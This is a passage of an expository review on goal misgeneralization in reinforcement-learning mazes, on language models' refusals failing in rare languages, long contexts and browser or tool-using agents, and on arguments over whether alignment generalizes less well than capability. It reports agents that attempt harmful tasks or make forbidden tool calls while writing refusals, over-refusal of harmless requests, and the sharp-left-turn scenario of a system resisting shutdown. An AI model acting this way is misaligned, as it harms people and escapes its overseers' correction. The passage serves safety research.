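These results suggest that relevant variation matters more than total variation. Cheese on a Dish gives the clearest test. The walls, mouse, cheese and dish all change position from level to level, whatever the share of distinguishing levels, but in ordinary levels the cheese and dish always move together. Separating them in 1% of levels adds no new cheese positions and no extra practice, yet it was enough to make the randomized agents go for the cheese.

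Kirk and colleagues' example of friction and gravity has the same problem. A new combination is still a form of breadth, so the experiment does not test relevance separately from breadth. It does show that the number of levels and the range of each factor are poor guides to which goal an agent will learn. CoinRun suggests the same, since an agent trained on 100,000 varied levels was almost as indifferent to the coin as one that ignored coins altogether. None of these experiments directly compared relevant with irrelevant variety by adding equal amounts of each to the same training set.

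Distinguishing situations are not sufficient on their own, either. Agents that trained only on levels with ten keys did worse on the ordinary levels with three. And some agents that had mostly learned to seek the cheese still had blind spots, particular positions in the maze where they failed to get it. (The maps that revealed these spots come from one agent per setting.)

The evidence about safety is indirect. These experiments measure how well an agent achieves its intended goal, with no separate penalty for harm, and failing to reach the cheese in a maze harms no one. The results apply to a delivery robot if avoiding people is part of its rewarded goal, but the share of its training that would need to take place on crowded floors is unlikely to match the corresponding share for the maze.

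### What settles the goal when training does not

When the training levels don't distinguish between two goals, some other factor determines which one the agent pursues. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour instead of shape.

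Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape generally influenced agents' choices more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each agent to reach another. They tested 108 agents on mazes containing each of 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. The contrast between the two results suggests that the feature an agent follows depends on the details of the images and the network, so engineers cannot count on it being the intended one.

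The agents' choices were also surprisingly consistent, given that the agents had never had to choose between goals in training. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

Earlier training had a lasting effect. In Brown and Young's model, the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the current goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and the agent learns all features equally fast.

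- Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each.
- Training next on a black cross starts from a total of 0.5, because cross already has value. The missing 0.5 is split equally, which brings cross to 0.75 and black to 0.25.
- Red keeps its 0.5. The red cross is now worth 1.25 and the black cross 1.

The agent would therefore tend to choose the old goal over the one it learned last. Brown and Young fitted the full model, which lets some features count more than others, only to agents with one stage of training, and it then predicted the behaviour of agents with two. They ran each agent's training only once, in small mazes with a single type of network. Still, the result means that a description of the latest training set can leave out part of what determines an agent's goal. Brown and Young studied the question partly because language models also train in several stages.

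The length of training also affects which goal an agent learns. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked agents as they trained on a simplified Cheese in the Corner without inner walls. In a typical run, with the cheese randomly placed in 60% of levels, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to head for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later learned to go directly to the cheese. Stopping training during the middle stage would have produced an agent with the wrong goal, even though the cheese was randomly placed in most training levels.

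Elliott and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. In their theory, learning can favour a simpler policy with higher regret as long as

n / log n < δλ / δG,

where n is the number of runs so far, δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy, and δG is the extra regret of the simpler one. Their estimate of complexity rose from about 28 in the first stage to 126 in the second and 329 in the third.

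The inequality also shows why the share of distinguishing levels, α, matters. The corner policy has extra regret only on those levels, so δG is proportional to α. Halving α doubles the right-hand side, so the agent needs roughly twice as much experience before it favors the better policy. The theorem describes an idealized form of Bayesian learning, and how exactly it relates to ordinary training is an open problem, but the stages in the experiments fit its predictions.

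### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee for minimax regret covers only levels that the adversary can produce. PLR⊥ replays levels that the ordinary generator has already made, so if the generator makes no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ has none to find. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the generator made no distinguishing levels. Engineers do not have to know in advance which substitute the agent will learn, but their simulator must be able to produce levels that expose it. For example, if a simulator has no people in it, no method of selecting levels can give the agent a crowded corridor to train on.

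A readable policy may help engineers work out what variation is missing from training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies in the form of decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests, and uses them to detect goal misgeneralization in a grid with lava. If a tree tests the agent's position but not the goal's, the engineers know that they need to vary the goal's position during training.

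The other main assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the delivery robot loses reward for every second it takes, but the engineers forgot to penalize collisions. A robot that waits for a patient on crutches then has high regret, because a robot that pushed past would score better. The adversary would repeatedly select crowded corridors, and training would remove the robot's caution. Plain randomization would also discourage caution, but less often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may well be wrong in such unusual cases.

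Some methods try to teach the intended goal without giving a reward in the situations that distinguish it from a substitute. In the *CoinRun* study, the agent ACE kept learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information in them. The study reports that ACE generalized to the correct goal, though it still needed access to those levels.

The examples in a small training set can fit both the intended rule and a spurious one. This ambiguity can also produce shortcuts in refusal training. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) adds a plain-language description of the task as an extra training signal to help the model learn the intended rule. Developers then have to describe the rule correctly instead of finding counterexamples.

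Even with the right levels and the right reward, the adversary that designs the levels can fail if its estimate of regret is wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes collusion in PAIRED, an early regret-based method. PAIRED trains two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on the same levels and treats the amount by which the protagonist scores below the antagonist as the protagonist's regret. The adversary gets more reward when the antagonist does well, so it has an incentive to help the antagonist instead of setting both agents a fair test. A large difference in scores therefore need not mean that the protagonist has missed anything important.

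Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, address the weakness that appeared in Keys and Chests, where the regret estimate depended on the agent having done well at least once. Their estimate compares the highest value that the agent's value network predicts during part of a run with how that part turned out. If the network predicts a value of 0.8 at one position and the run then yields only 0.3, the estimated regret is about 0.5. They also build each maze while the agent explores it, so the level generator gets quicker feedback on which parts caused difficulty. Their test mazes include a rare, difficult kind in which the agent must fetch a key to get past a locked door. The combination consistently beat existing methods, especially in larger mazes.

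This estimate could itself fail when the agent has learned the wrong goal. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the value network gave no extra value to a visible coin, so an estimate based on that network might show no loss when the agent ran past the coin. Mead and colleagues also assign a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, to avoid wasting practice on impossible mazes. If an agent never went for the cheese, a solvable maze would also score zero. Their experiments measured how well agents solved mazes and did not include an agent that could reach the goal but had learned to pursue something else.

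## Refusals and capabilities when language, format or tools change

Language models are first pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code in many languages. Developers then train them on a much smaller set of examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that this difference in breadth causes many failures of refusal, through what they called mismatched generalization. If pretraining covers some kind of input and safety training does not, a model may understand a harmful request in that form and carry it out, even though it would refuse the same request in an ordinary English chat.

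The hypothesis predicts that when the language, format or tools change, models refuse harmful requests less often but remain capable. Many studies test only the first prediction. A model that no longer understands a request may also stop refusing it, but its answer is then unlikely to help anyone do harm. To tell whether a model has become less capable or only less likely to refuse, researchers have to measure how well it handles harmless tasks under the same change.

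### Allowing for what a model cannot do

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed a score that makes this allowance. They trained each reward model on one kind of instruction and tested it on another. Reward models judge which of two responses follows an instruction better, and developers use them to train other models. If a reward model trained on English does badly on Spanish, the training may have failed to carry over, or the model may know little Spanish.

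Their measure, elicitation, is the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is able to get right. Nobody can observe ability directly, so they estimate it by training the model on the new kind of instruction and recording its accuracy afterwards. If S is the accuracy on Spanish after training only on English, and T is the best accuracy they can reach by training on Spanish, then

El = S / T.

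If S is 60% and T is 80%, elicitation is 75%, and the model misjudges many examples it could have judged correctly. If T is only 62%, elicitation is 97%, and weak Spanish explains nearly all the errors. Random guessing between two responses is 50% accurate, so its elicitation is 62.5% when T is 80%.

A second score, differential elicitation, corrects for what the model did before the extra training. It is (S − Z)/T, where Z is the model's accuracy before that training, when it picks whichever response it assigns a higher probability as text. If Z is 50% in the first case, differential elicitation is only 12.5%, because most of the 60% was there from the start.

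Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that T can be wrong. Training on the target may teach a new skill instead of revealing an old one, so they used at most 650 examples. The model may also learn a cue that gives away the correct answer. In their tests for flattery, certain prompts always went with the correct answer, so they estimated T on a version without those prompts.

They built 69 shifts of this kind. Some were simply large. For example, a model trained to judge answers to Python programming instructions judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. Average elicitation was 85% across the large shifts, but it fell to 53%, about the level of guessing, on shifts that separated following the instruction from sounding like typical internet text. The models had mostly learned to prefer text that resembled their pretraining data. As in the mazes, a big change in subject did less damage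 than a change that separated the intended goal from a substitute.

GENIES did not test refusals, but an equivalent score for them would be the share of requests a model refuses out of those it can tell are harmful. This score would not measure whether the model could also have carried out the requests, so researchers would have to test that separately.

### From common languages to rare ones

Most safety training data are in English or another widely used language. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three small open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by their share of a large public archive of web pages. Ten were high-resource languages, such as English and Japanese, which each make up more than 1% of the archive, and six were low-resource languages, such as Amharic and Yoruba, which each make up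 less than 0.1%. They used 572 harmful test prompts and 500 harmless ones in each language.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource languages | Harmful prompts refused, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The average was 78.9% in the seven languages between these groups, so most of the loss came in the low-resource languages. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group. Another language model labelled the refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 600.

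Aziz and colleagues then asked whether the models had failed to recognize harmful requests or had recognized them without refusing. They recorded each model's internal activity for every prompt as a long list of numbers, h(x). Using only high-resource languages, they subtracted the average list for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a "harmfulness direction" v, and the score of a new prompt is

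s(x) = h(x) · v.

The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most languages, including some where the model refused few harmful prompts, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall.

A made-up example shows how this can stop refusals. Suppose a model tends to refuse when the score is above 5. In English, harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2. In Amharic, they average 4 and 1. The two groups are still far apart, but most harmful prompts in Amharic score below 5, so the model tends not to refuse them.

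To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the harmfulness signal inside Qwen2.5. This restored refusals in low-resource languages, but it took a larger boost than in high-resource ones. The model still answered some harmful prompts, so a weak signal does not explain every failure.

They also trained a small classifier on the signal and adjusted its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. The signal was then strengthened for prompts classed as harmful and removed for the rest. In the low-resource languages, this widened the average gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts to 54.5 percentage points, up from about 34 in the original test. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught the models to recognize harm in Amharic, which supports the view that the models already had most of the information they needed.

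The experiment provides good evidence that models still recognize harm in languages where they refuse less often. It is weaker evidence that they keep their dangerous capabilities in those languages, because Aziz and colleagues did not grade how useful the answers were in each language. The low refusal rate on harmless prompts shows that the models kept trying to answer, but a garbled answer in Khmer would also count as a non-refusal.

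*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) shows that this concern is realistic. It compared refusals in English and Somali, with harmless prompts as a control. The models gave many unclear responses to harmful prompts in Somali, and the control showed that this was partly because their Somali was poor. A gap in refusals remained, since models that refused reliably in English often did not refuse clearly in Somali, even when the prompt included an explicit safety cue. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) also warns that tests in rare languages often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure.

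Aya-23, a model built for 23 languages that do not include Somali, had the lowest Somali refusal rate of the models tested. Its general training in many languages did not automatically make refusals transfer to another language.

### Smaller gaps in newer models

The safety gap between languages has nearly disappeared in some stronger models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated an older multilingual safety test on 13 models and collected 81,900 responses in ten languages. The models gave unsafe responses 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

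The average hides a wide spread. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the strongest models at the start of 2026, unsafe responses were marginally less common in the low-resource languages. The rate was 2.8 points higher for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 points higher for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 points higher for Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper also states that every Google model was within one point, which its own figure for Gemini contradicts.)

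Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B's refusals fell by 24 points in low-resource languages, while Lee and colleagues found that its unsafe responses rose by only 0.7 points. Only Swahili was in both low-resource groups, so the choice of languages may account for much of the difference. The measures also differ, because an irrelevant or incoherent answer counts as a missing refusal but not as an unsafe response. Neither study measured how well the models performed ordinary tasks in each language.

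A change of language can also make models refuse more. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks about threats to national security and public safety. With short, plain versions of the harmful requests, five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean on average, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Some models also refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so part of the apparent safety gain was over-refusal.

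Sometimes a model responded safely to one version of a task and unsafely to another. In roughly a third of such cases where the model's written reasoning was readable, the reasoning identified the attempt at manipulation, but the model complied anyway. This agrees with the finding from the rare languages that a model can detect a problem without refusing.

### Safety training that did carry over

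Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found that another kind of safety training transferred well. They trained models to prefer harmless continuations of a text over toxic ones, using about 24,600 pairs in English. They then tested the models in 17 languages with prompts that tended to draw out abusive text, and collected 25 short continuations of each prompt.

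The small multilingual model mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before further training, and for 3.9% after further training only in English. The rate fell by a smaller proportion in larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23 8B. This is probably because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of the larger models' parameters but all of mGPT's.

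Li and colleagues traced the transfer to individual units in the network. Some units respond to toxic prompts in several languages and make toxic words in several languages more likely. English training reduced the activity of these units, which lowered toxicity in the other languages too. The effect on mGPT was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Transfer was generally stronger for languages in which a model was good at matching sentences with their English translations.

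They also tested capability, but only in BLOOM 7B. Its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese all changed by less than one percentage point after the training. The training did make the models' continuations somewhat less fluent and usually less varied.

Reductions in toxicity may carry over between languages more readily than refusals because the two behaviours require different things. Making abusive words less likely only requires reducing the activity of units that several languages share. To refuse, a model has to register that a request is harmful strongly enough to switch from helping to declining, and Aziz and colleagues found that this signal is weaker in rare languages. The explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it on the other's task. The toxicity result does show that safety training in one language can affect others.

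### From a chat window to a browser

Language models increasingly work as agents, which take actions with tools such as web browsers. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, collected 100 harmful tasks and wrote each as both a chat request and an instruction to a browser agent. For example, a request to write a deceptive message became an instruction to write it and send it from a webmail page. Most of the websites were imitations, so the agents could not hurt anyone.

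When requests were not disguised, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks in chat and 74% in the browser. In the browser, the other seven models attempted between 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 67% (GPT-4 Turbo). The attempt rate rose least for Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus, which attempted 11% in the browser, so a large increase was not inevitable even among models of the same period.

Kumar and colleagues tried to find out which part of the change mattered. They put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before the chat requests, because browser agents also read long pages. This increased harmful responses from Gemini 1.5 but not from the other models. Giving the models tools in an otherwise ordinary chat had little effect. The researchers suspect that safety training included few examples of agents at work, which combine long inputs, tools and a record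 of past actions. They could not check this because they did not have access to the training data.

The researchers also added details to the chat requests, such as a recipient and a website, because a browser agent needs them. Some of the difference could therefore come from the more specific instructions.

They also counted attempts at harmful tasks. Attempts and refusals can overlap, because some agents wrote that they could not help and then continued with the task. Agents did not necessarily complete the harmful tasks they attempted.

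To check capability, the researchers gave each agent ten harmless browser tasks. They dropped a second type of browser agent that failed this check, and every remaining agent completed all ten tasks. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 74%, so the check would miss a moderate loss of skill, but it rules out a general collapse. GPT-4o's result is therefore fairly direct evidence that capability outlasts refusal, though for a model from 2024.

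### From short contexts to long ones

The results for long inputs are much less clear-cut. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 44 agent tasks, such as finding information and posting it online. They used the easiest form of each task, with a hint and detailed instructions, and added up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated material. Each task had a harmful and a harmless version, so they could measure how the added material affected both refusals and capability.

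The table shows the results when the added material consisted of random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit |
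| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest length tested | Stayed very high |

The paper reports Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in its summary but about 40%, half the original rate, in its results. At that length the model could no longer do the harmless tasks at all, and its score on the harmful ones also collapsed, so it could do little damage even though it refused less often. With either figure, a study that counted only refusals would report a serious loss of safety and miss the loss of capability.

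GPT-4.1-nano's refusals would mislead in the other direction. They rose eightfold, which looks like greater caution, but the model's score on harmless tasks halved. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that no longer follows its instructions may reply that it cannot help, and a judge will count that as a refusal.

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to the pattern that mismatched generalization predicts. With up to 50,000 added tokens, its refusals fell slightly and its score on harmful tasks rose, while its performance on harmless tasks held up fairly well. The effect was small and reversed at greater lengths.

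Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1-nano both accept inputs of at least a million tokens, yet they were failing at 100,000 or 200,000. Accepting a long input is therefore not evidence that training prepared a model to work with one. Random tokens are an unusually harsh test. GPT-4.1-nano did better when the added material was ordinary prose, and both models' performance declined more slowly when the added material came before the task instead of after it.

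### From words to actions

An agent can decline a request in its written reply and still carry it out with its tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models for this, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models worked in simulated offices in fields such as medicine, finance and law, with tools for looking up records. Each field had seven scenarios in which someone sought forbidden data and two with legitimate requests. Different instructions and repeated trials brought the total to 17,420 runs.

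The researchers judged tool use by fixed rules about which calls were forbidden. They classed the written reply as safe if it contained a refusal and revealed none of the personal data they had planted. A run counts towards their measure, GAP, if the reply is safe but the agent attempted a forbidden call.

This happened with all six models, and in 219 runs it happened even though the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorized and to explain why it could not comply if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. The wording of the instructions also strongly affected the models' actions. Switching from the most cautious wording to the wording that encouraged tool use changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

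These cases are harder to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the reply that came after all the tool calls had finished. A model might open a file, find patient records in it and then decline to pass them on. That is still a violation, because the model should not have opened the file, but it differs from promising not to act and then acting. In some runs, a filter also blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. A refusal at the end of such a run may just report the block.

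The study shows that a written refusal is poor evidence of what an agent has done. It doesn't show that moving from chat to tools reduced the refusal rate, because it didn't also test the models on the same requests without tools. A low GAP score doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in writing scores zero no matter how many forbidden tool calls it makes.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in a more realistic setting, with 356 office tasks and a working browser, file system and command line. Some users had harmful aims. Others made innocent requests that an agent could carry out in a dangerous way, such as by exposing a password. Between 35% and 49% of runs ended before the agent could do anything unsafe, often because it lacked the capability to navigate a website or log in.

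Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore calculated the rate of unsafe behaviour only for runs that reached the risky point, much as elicitation leaves out examples that a model cannot get right. Multiplying this rate by the share of runs that reached that point gives the share of all tasks that ended in unsafe behaviour.

| Model | Failed before the risky point | Unsafe, of runs that reached it | Unsafe, of all tasks |
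|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 29.6% |

These tests had no chat version, so they cannot show whether the models refused less often when they took actions than when they answered in chat. The unsafe runs also include innocent requests that the models handled carelessly, where the right response was to do the task safely instead of refusing.

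Improving skill can hide an improvement in safety. Among runs that reached the risky point, GPT-5's rate of unsafe behaviour was 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4o's. But GPT-5 also reached that point more often, so its rate of unsafe outcomes across all tasks was only two points lower. If GPT-5 had reached the risky point in every task and behaved unsafely at the same rate, 52.6% of its tasks would have ended in unsafe behaviour.

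## Arguments that safety generalizes less well than capability

Language models may refuse harmful requests less reliably in rare languages or when using a browser only because their safety training was less varied than their pretraining. If so, broader safety training should close much of the gap. A more pessimistic view is that safe behaviour generalizes less well than skill even when training covers both equally broadly.

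The best-known case for the pessimistic view is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Soares is concerned with the alignment of future systems far more capable than those of 2022. Alignment here means that a system pursues the goals its developers intended and accepts the restrictions they place on it.

### Skills that spread and goals that do not

Soares's argument has four main premises.

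1. An AI system will eventually become skilled so far outside its training that it can master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
2. Very different kinds of training all teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so these skills spread to new domains.
3. The same lessons serve any goal, and nothing comparable draws a system's goals towards the ones its developers intended.
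4. Greater capability also works against the developers' restrictions, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running.

He concludes that capabilities will at some point leap ahead while alignment falls apart, a change he calls the "sharp left turn".

The delivery robot can illustrate the second and third premises. Suppose it treats a wet floor as dry and slides past the door. Its sensors record the mistake, and the slide delays it whether its goal is to serve patients or only to be fast, so experience in any building will tend to correct its estimate of friction. But if its goal is only to be fast, it won't discover in any building that this goal is wrong. When it pushes past a patient on crutches, the parcel arrives sooner, as it predicted, so it has no prediction error to correct.

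Soares expects safety to generalize less well than capability even after broad training. He imagines a developer who trains a system in many video games and simulations, where it learns to pursue objectives stated in English and to let certain characters remove it from the game. It also learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. He predicts that when the system becomes much more capable, its training against wishful thinking will carry over, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its training to accept shutdown will not, because shutdown interferes with most goals.

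His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them hunger and a sex drive rather than a wish to spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing.

### What evidence the premises need

The first premise is a forecast about future systems, and experiments on present ones can provide only weak evidence for or against it. The second needs evidence that training in one domain improves skill in others. The experiments with robots and tool-using models support a modest version, since varied training often helped on unfamiliar tasks. But those tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks, and sometimes performance didn't improve at all. Also, real-world feedback corrects a mistake only if the system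 can observe the result.

To support the third premise, researchers need cases in which training produces skill but does not determine the goal. In CoinRun, for example, agents learned to play well but ran past the coin. More recently, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained language models on documents about how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. The result supports Soares's claim that the same training is compatible with several goals. It also shows that developers have another way to influence which goal a model adopts.

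Training a model on documents that encourage aligned behaviour may have little effect in situations unlike those documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared training on such documents with training on documents that encouraged the opposite. The choice of documents affected the model's behaviour in tests close to the training material, but the effect shrank in less similar tests and was not substantial in more realistic chat and agent tests. To show that values generalize less well than skills, researchers would also have to teach a skill in the same way and measure how well it generalized.

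In the maze experiments, reward corrected the agents' goal once enough levels separated the cheese from its substitute, so "nothing corrects values" is too strong as a description of training. The premise fits better where there is no such signal, which includes much of what a system does after deployment if nobody checks it.

The fourth premise needs a different kind of evidence. In a follow-up post, Soares distinguishes alignment failing to generalize from a system losing alignment properties it already had. To test for the second, researchers would need a system that respected its restrictions at first and stopped doing so because it became more capable. A CoinRun agent that never learned to seek the coin is not an example of this.

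Soares is not reassured that language models answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, because he expects systems to improve on many alignment tests before the sharp left turn. He would reconsider if researchers gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or perhaps if systems passed important thresholds of capability without such a turn. He admits that people who doubt his view now are likely to go on doubting it until it is too late. Ordinary safety benchmarks therefore provide little evidence for or against this premise.

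One commenter on the post also objects to the premise on timing. The commenter accepts that accurate thinking and the coherent pursuit of goals may each have a common logical structure, but asks why a system couldn't become superhuman at science long before it began to resist shutdown.

The evolution analogy is a single case, and critics dispute that it resembles AI training. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that human capabilities took off for reasons specific to evolution. Soares himself says the invention of culture may have given humans their advantage, in which case systems that already learn from human culture might not make a similar leap. Human developers can also foresee problems and change the training, which natural selection could not do. Soares accepts this but doubts that existing research plans make good use of it.

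### Why judging may be easier than achieving

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite conclusion in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a conjecture in a paper on training language models from human feedback, that the reward model "usually generalizes better than the policy". The policy has to bring about an outcome that the reward model only has to judge.

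Millidge points out that developers often build a reward model by adding a small component to a large language model. The component works well without much training, which suggests that the large model has already learned most of what it needs to judge outcomes. People constantly discuss their values, so the pretraining data contains many such discussions. He also notes that in computer science, checking a proof is generally much easier than finding one.

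He draws a similar comparison with humans. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it, and adults find it easier to criticize results than to produce them. He thinks few human problems arise because people mistake bad situations for good ones.

A system that does not know whether an outcome is good can simply assume that it is bad and avoid it. There is no similarly simple rule for reaching an outcome when the system does not know how, since it must explore and still act precisely enough to succeed.

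This advantage depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. In CoinRun, the value network rated positions by the end wall highest, whether or not the coin was there. Avoiding everything uncertain also has the usual drawbacks of a conservative policy. The comparison with proofs is limited too, because a proof checker applies fixed rules, while no agreed rules determine whether a robot should wake a sleeping patient to deliver medicine.

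To support Millidge's argument, researchers would have to show that judgement holds up under a shift that reduces performance. Clymer and colleagues' GENIES experiments measured judgement but not performance. Judgement held up well across subjects, as Millidge would expect, but it often relied on a substitute for the intended standard.

Millidge's other evidence includes the trouble AI agents had with long real-world tasks in 2024. That evidence has weakened as agents have improved.

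### Recognizing harm and avoiding it

Soares could accept nearly everything Millidge claims about judgement. A very capable system would presumably understand human values well, just as humans came to understand genetic fitness without adopting it as a goal. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later defence of Soares's side, argues that the main obstacle is that training's bias towards simple solutions helps intelligent behaviour generalize more than it helps aligned behaviour, rather than that AI systems will be confused about what their supervisors want.

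In Aziz and colleagues' experiments, models' recognition of harm carried over to rare languages better than their refusal did. This supports Millidge's view of judgement and Soares's view of behaviour, although the models failed because a signal was weak, not because they were pursuing goals of their own.

Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how developers can instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habits and not only from explicit plans. He also warns that a policy trained directly against a reward model may find outcomes that the reward model wrongly rates highly, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. A reward model can therefore be accurate on ordinary outcomes and still fail on the unusual ones that a strong policy finds.

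In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes reconciles the two positions partly by arguing that they assume different amounts of supervision. If engineers review the delivery robot's behaviour every evening, for example, they can correct its goals as well as its skills. If it learns alone for a year, its experience in the building keeps correcting its skills but not its goals. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, though he suggests some approaches that might work.

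### From a task to its controller

These arguments are hard to test because they rely on broad terms such as "capability" and "values". *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim that can be expressed mathematically. It argues that the relationship between a task and a safe way to do it can be more complex than the relationship between a task and any way to do it. Safety would then be harder than capability to learn from a limited set of tasks, even if a teacher demonstrated safe behaviour perfectly on every one. This explanation does not depend on Soares's third premise, because here the teacher corrects every action.

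Suppose the delivery robot has to stay near the middle of a corridor. Let x be its distance from the centre, u its steering correction and w a push from outside, such as a bump in the floor. At each step,

x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t.

A is the share of the deviation that remains if the robot does nothing, B is the strength of its steering, and D is the effect of a push. The cost of a run is

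Σ_t ( Q·x_t² + R·u_t² ),

where R is the cost of steering effort and Q says how much the task penalizes being off-centre. A tray of full glasses calls for a higher Q than a bag of laundry. In the general version, x, u and w are lists of numbers and the other letters are matrices.

A controller is a rule K that turns the deviation x into a correction u = K·x. For each task Q, the ordinary controller K_unsafe(Q) gives the lowest expected cost when the pushes are random and average zero. The safe controller K_safe(Q) gives the lowest cost under the worst sequence of pushes with a limited total strength. Control engineers call this H-infinity robustness.

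The task-to-controller mapping takes a task and returns the best controller for it. Its Lipschitz constant measures how sharply the right controller can change when the task changes:

Lip(K) = max over Q₁ ≠ Q₂ of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

(If no single pair reaches the maximum, the constant is the smallest number that no pair exceeds.)

This matters for generalization because an agent has to infer what to do on a new task from tasks it has seen. If it uses the controller for the most similar training task, its error is at most Lip(K) times the distance between the two tasks, so a steeper mapping allows a larger error at the same distance. Learning theory also connects steeper mappings with harder generalization for neural networks, which do not simply copy the nearest example. Slutzky and colleagues rely on that theory and do not prove a generalization error directly.

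### The theorem

The theorem states that, under three assumptions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ [ α³ / ( ‖A‖·(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖) ) ] · Lip(K_unsafe).

Here ‖A‖ is the most that the matrix A can stretch a vector, and the other norms are defined the same way. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1. It is high when the direction of movement with the slowest natural recovery is also the one where steering is strongest and takes the least effort.

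The assumptions are as follows.

- Deviations die away quickly enough by themselves, with ‖A‖ < 1 / (1 + √2 + √2·‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖).
- A, B and D are symmetric, and the order in which they and R are multiplied makes no difference. The problem then splits into independent one-dimensional problems.
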